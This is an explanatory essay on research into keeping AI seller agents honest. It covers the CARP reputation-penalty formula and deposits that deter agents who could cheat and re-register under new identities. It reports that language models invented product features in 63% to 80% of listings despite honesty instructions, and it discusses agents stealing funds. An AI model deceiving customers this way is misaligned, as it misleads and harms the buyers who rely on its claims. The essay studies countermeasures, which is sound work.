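A marketplace often can't reward honesty directly because it doesn't know which claims are true. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated an online shop in which language models wrote product listings. Under competitive pressure, the models invented product features at rates of 63% to 80%, even though they had been told to be honest. The platform saw only complaints, some of which satisfied customers had filed by mistake.

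A penalty proportional to complaints would hurt honest sellers too. The researchers' alternative, called CARP, lowers a seller's reputation r, on a scale from 0 to 1, by

c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

D is the share of customers who complain, τ is the share that the platform allows without penalty, and c sets the overall severity of the penalty. The researchers set τ to about 7.5%, so a seller with complaints from 5% of customers loses nothing. They set λ to about 3.6, which makes the penalty for the same share of complaints 4.6 times as large for a seller with the highest rating as for one with the lowest. The larger penalty compensates for customers checking a highly rated seller's claims less carefully, which makes them less likely to notice a lie. If c is 0.2 and 20% of customers complain, a five-star seller loses a little over half a star.

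Yang, Wang and colleagues report that CARP produced the best combined outcome for consumers and honest sellers of any policy they compared, with all four models tested. But the models invented far fewer features only when the researchers followed each fall in a seller's rating with a short note reminding the seller to watch its reputation and sales. Sellers whose ratings never fell kept inventing features. The penalty therefore gave the models a reason to be honest, but they needed the reminder to connect their lost sales with their false claims.

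The platform also needs to know how many complaints an honest seller would get. The researchers suggest estimating this from the sellers with the fewest complaints, which works best when nearly honest sellers are the largest group. That condition is doubtful in a market where most models lied. The researchers also had to assume, rather than measure, how quickly customers' scrutiny falls as a seller's rating rises.

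A reputation penalty does little to deter a seller who can start again under a new name. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) studies this problem for AI agents that take payments and build public records but have no person or company behind them that others can hold responsible. Some blockchain systems already allow such agents, and creating a new identity on them is cheap. A good reputation is worth protecting, but it also makes cheating more tempting because customers trust the agent with more money.

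Suppose an agent with a good record could steal $100. Rebuilding a reputation under a new name would cost it $30 in future earnings and $10 for the new identity, so it would gain $60 by cheating. A deposit of more than $60, which the agent forfeits if it cheats, would remove the temptation. In the market simulated by Lei and colleagues, sellers who could stake money on their claims made far fewer dishonest sales.

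Deposits tie up money that honest agents could use elsewhere. Gatta and colleagues point out that this can also reduce the effort that an honest agent puts into its work. Somebody still has to decide when an agent has cheated. If an agent forfeits its deposit whenever a task fails, an honest agent will refuse difficult tasks, much as the adviser in *Paying for Failure* rejected good projects. Taking the deposit only when a claim is proved false avoids this problem, but only in markets where someone can check the claim.
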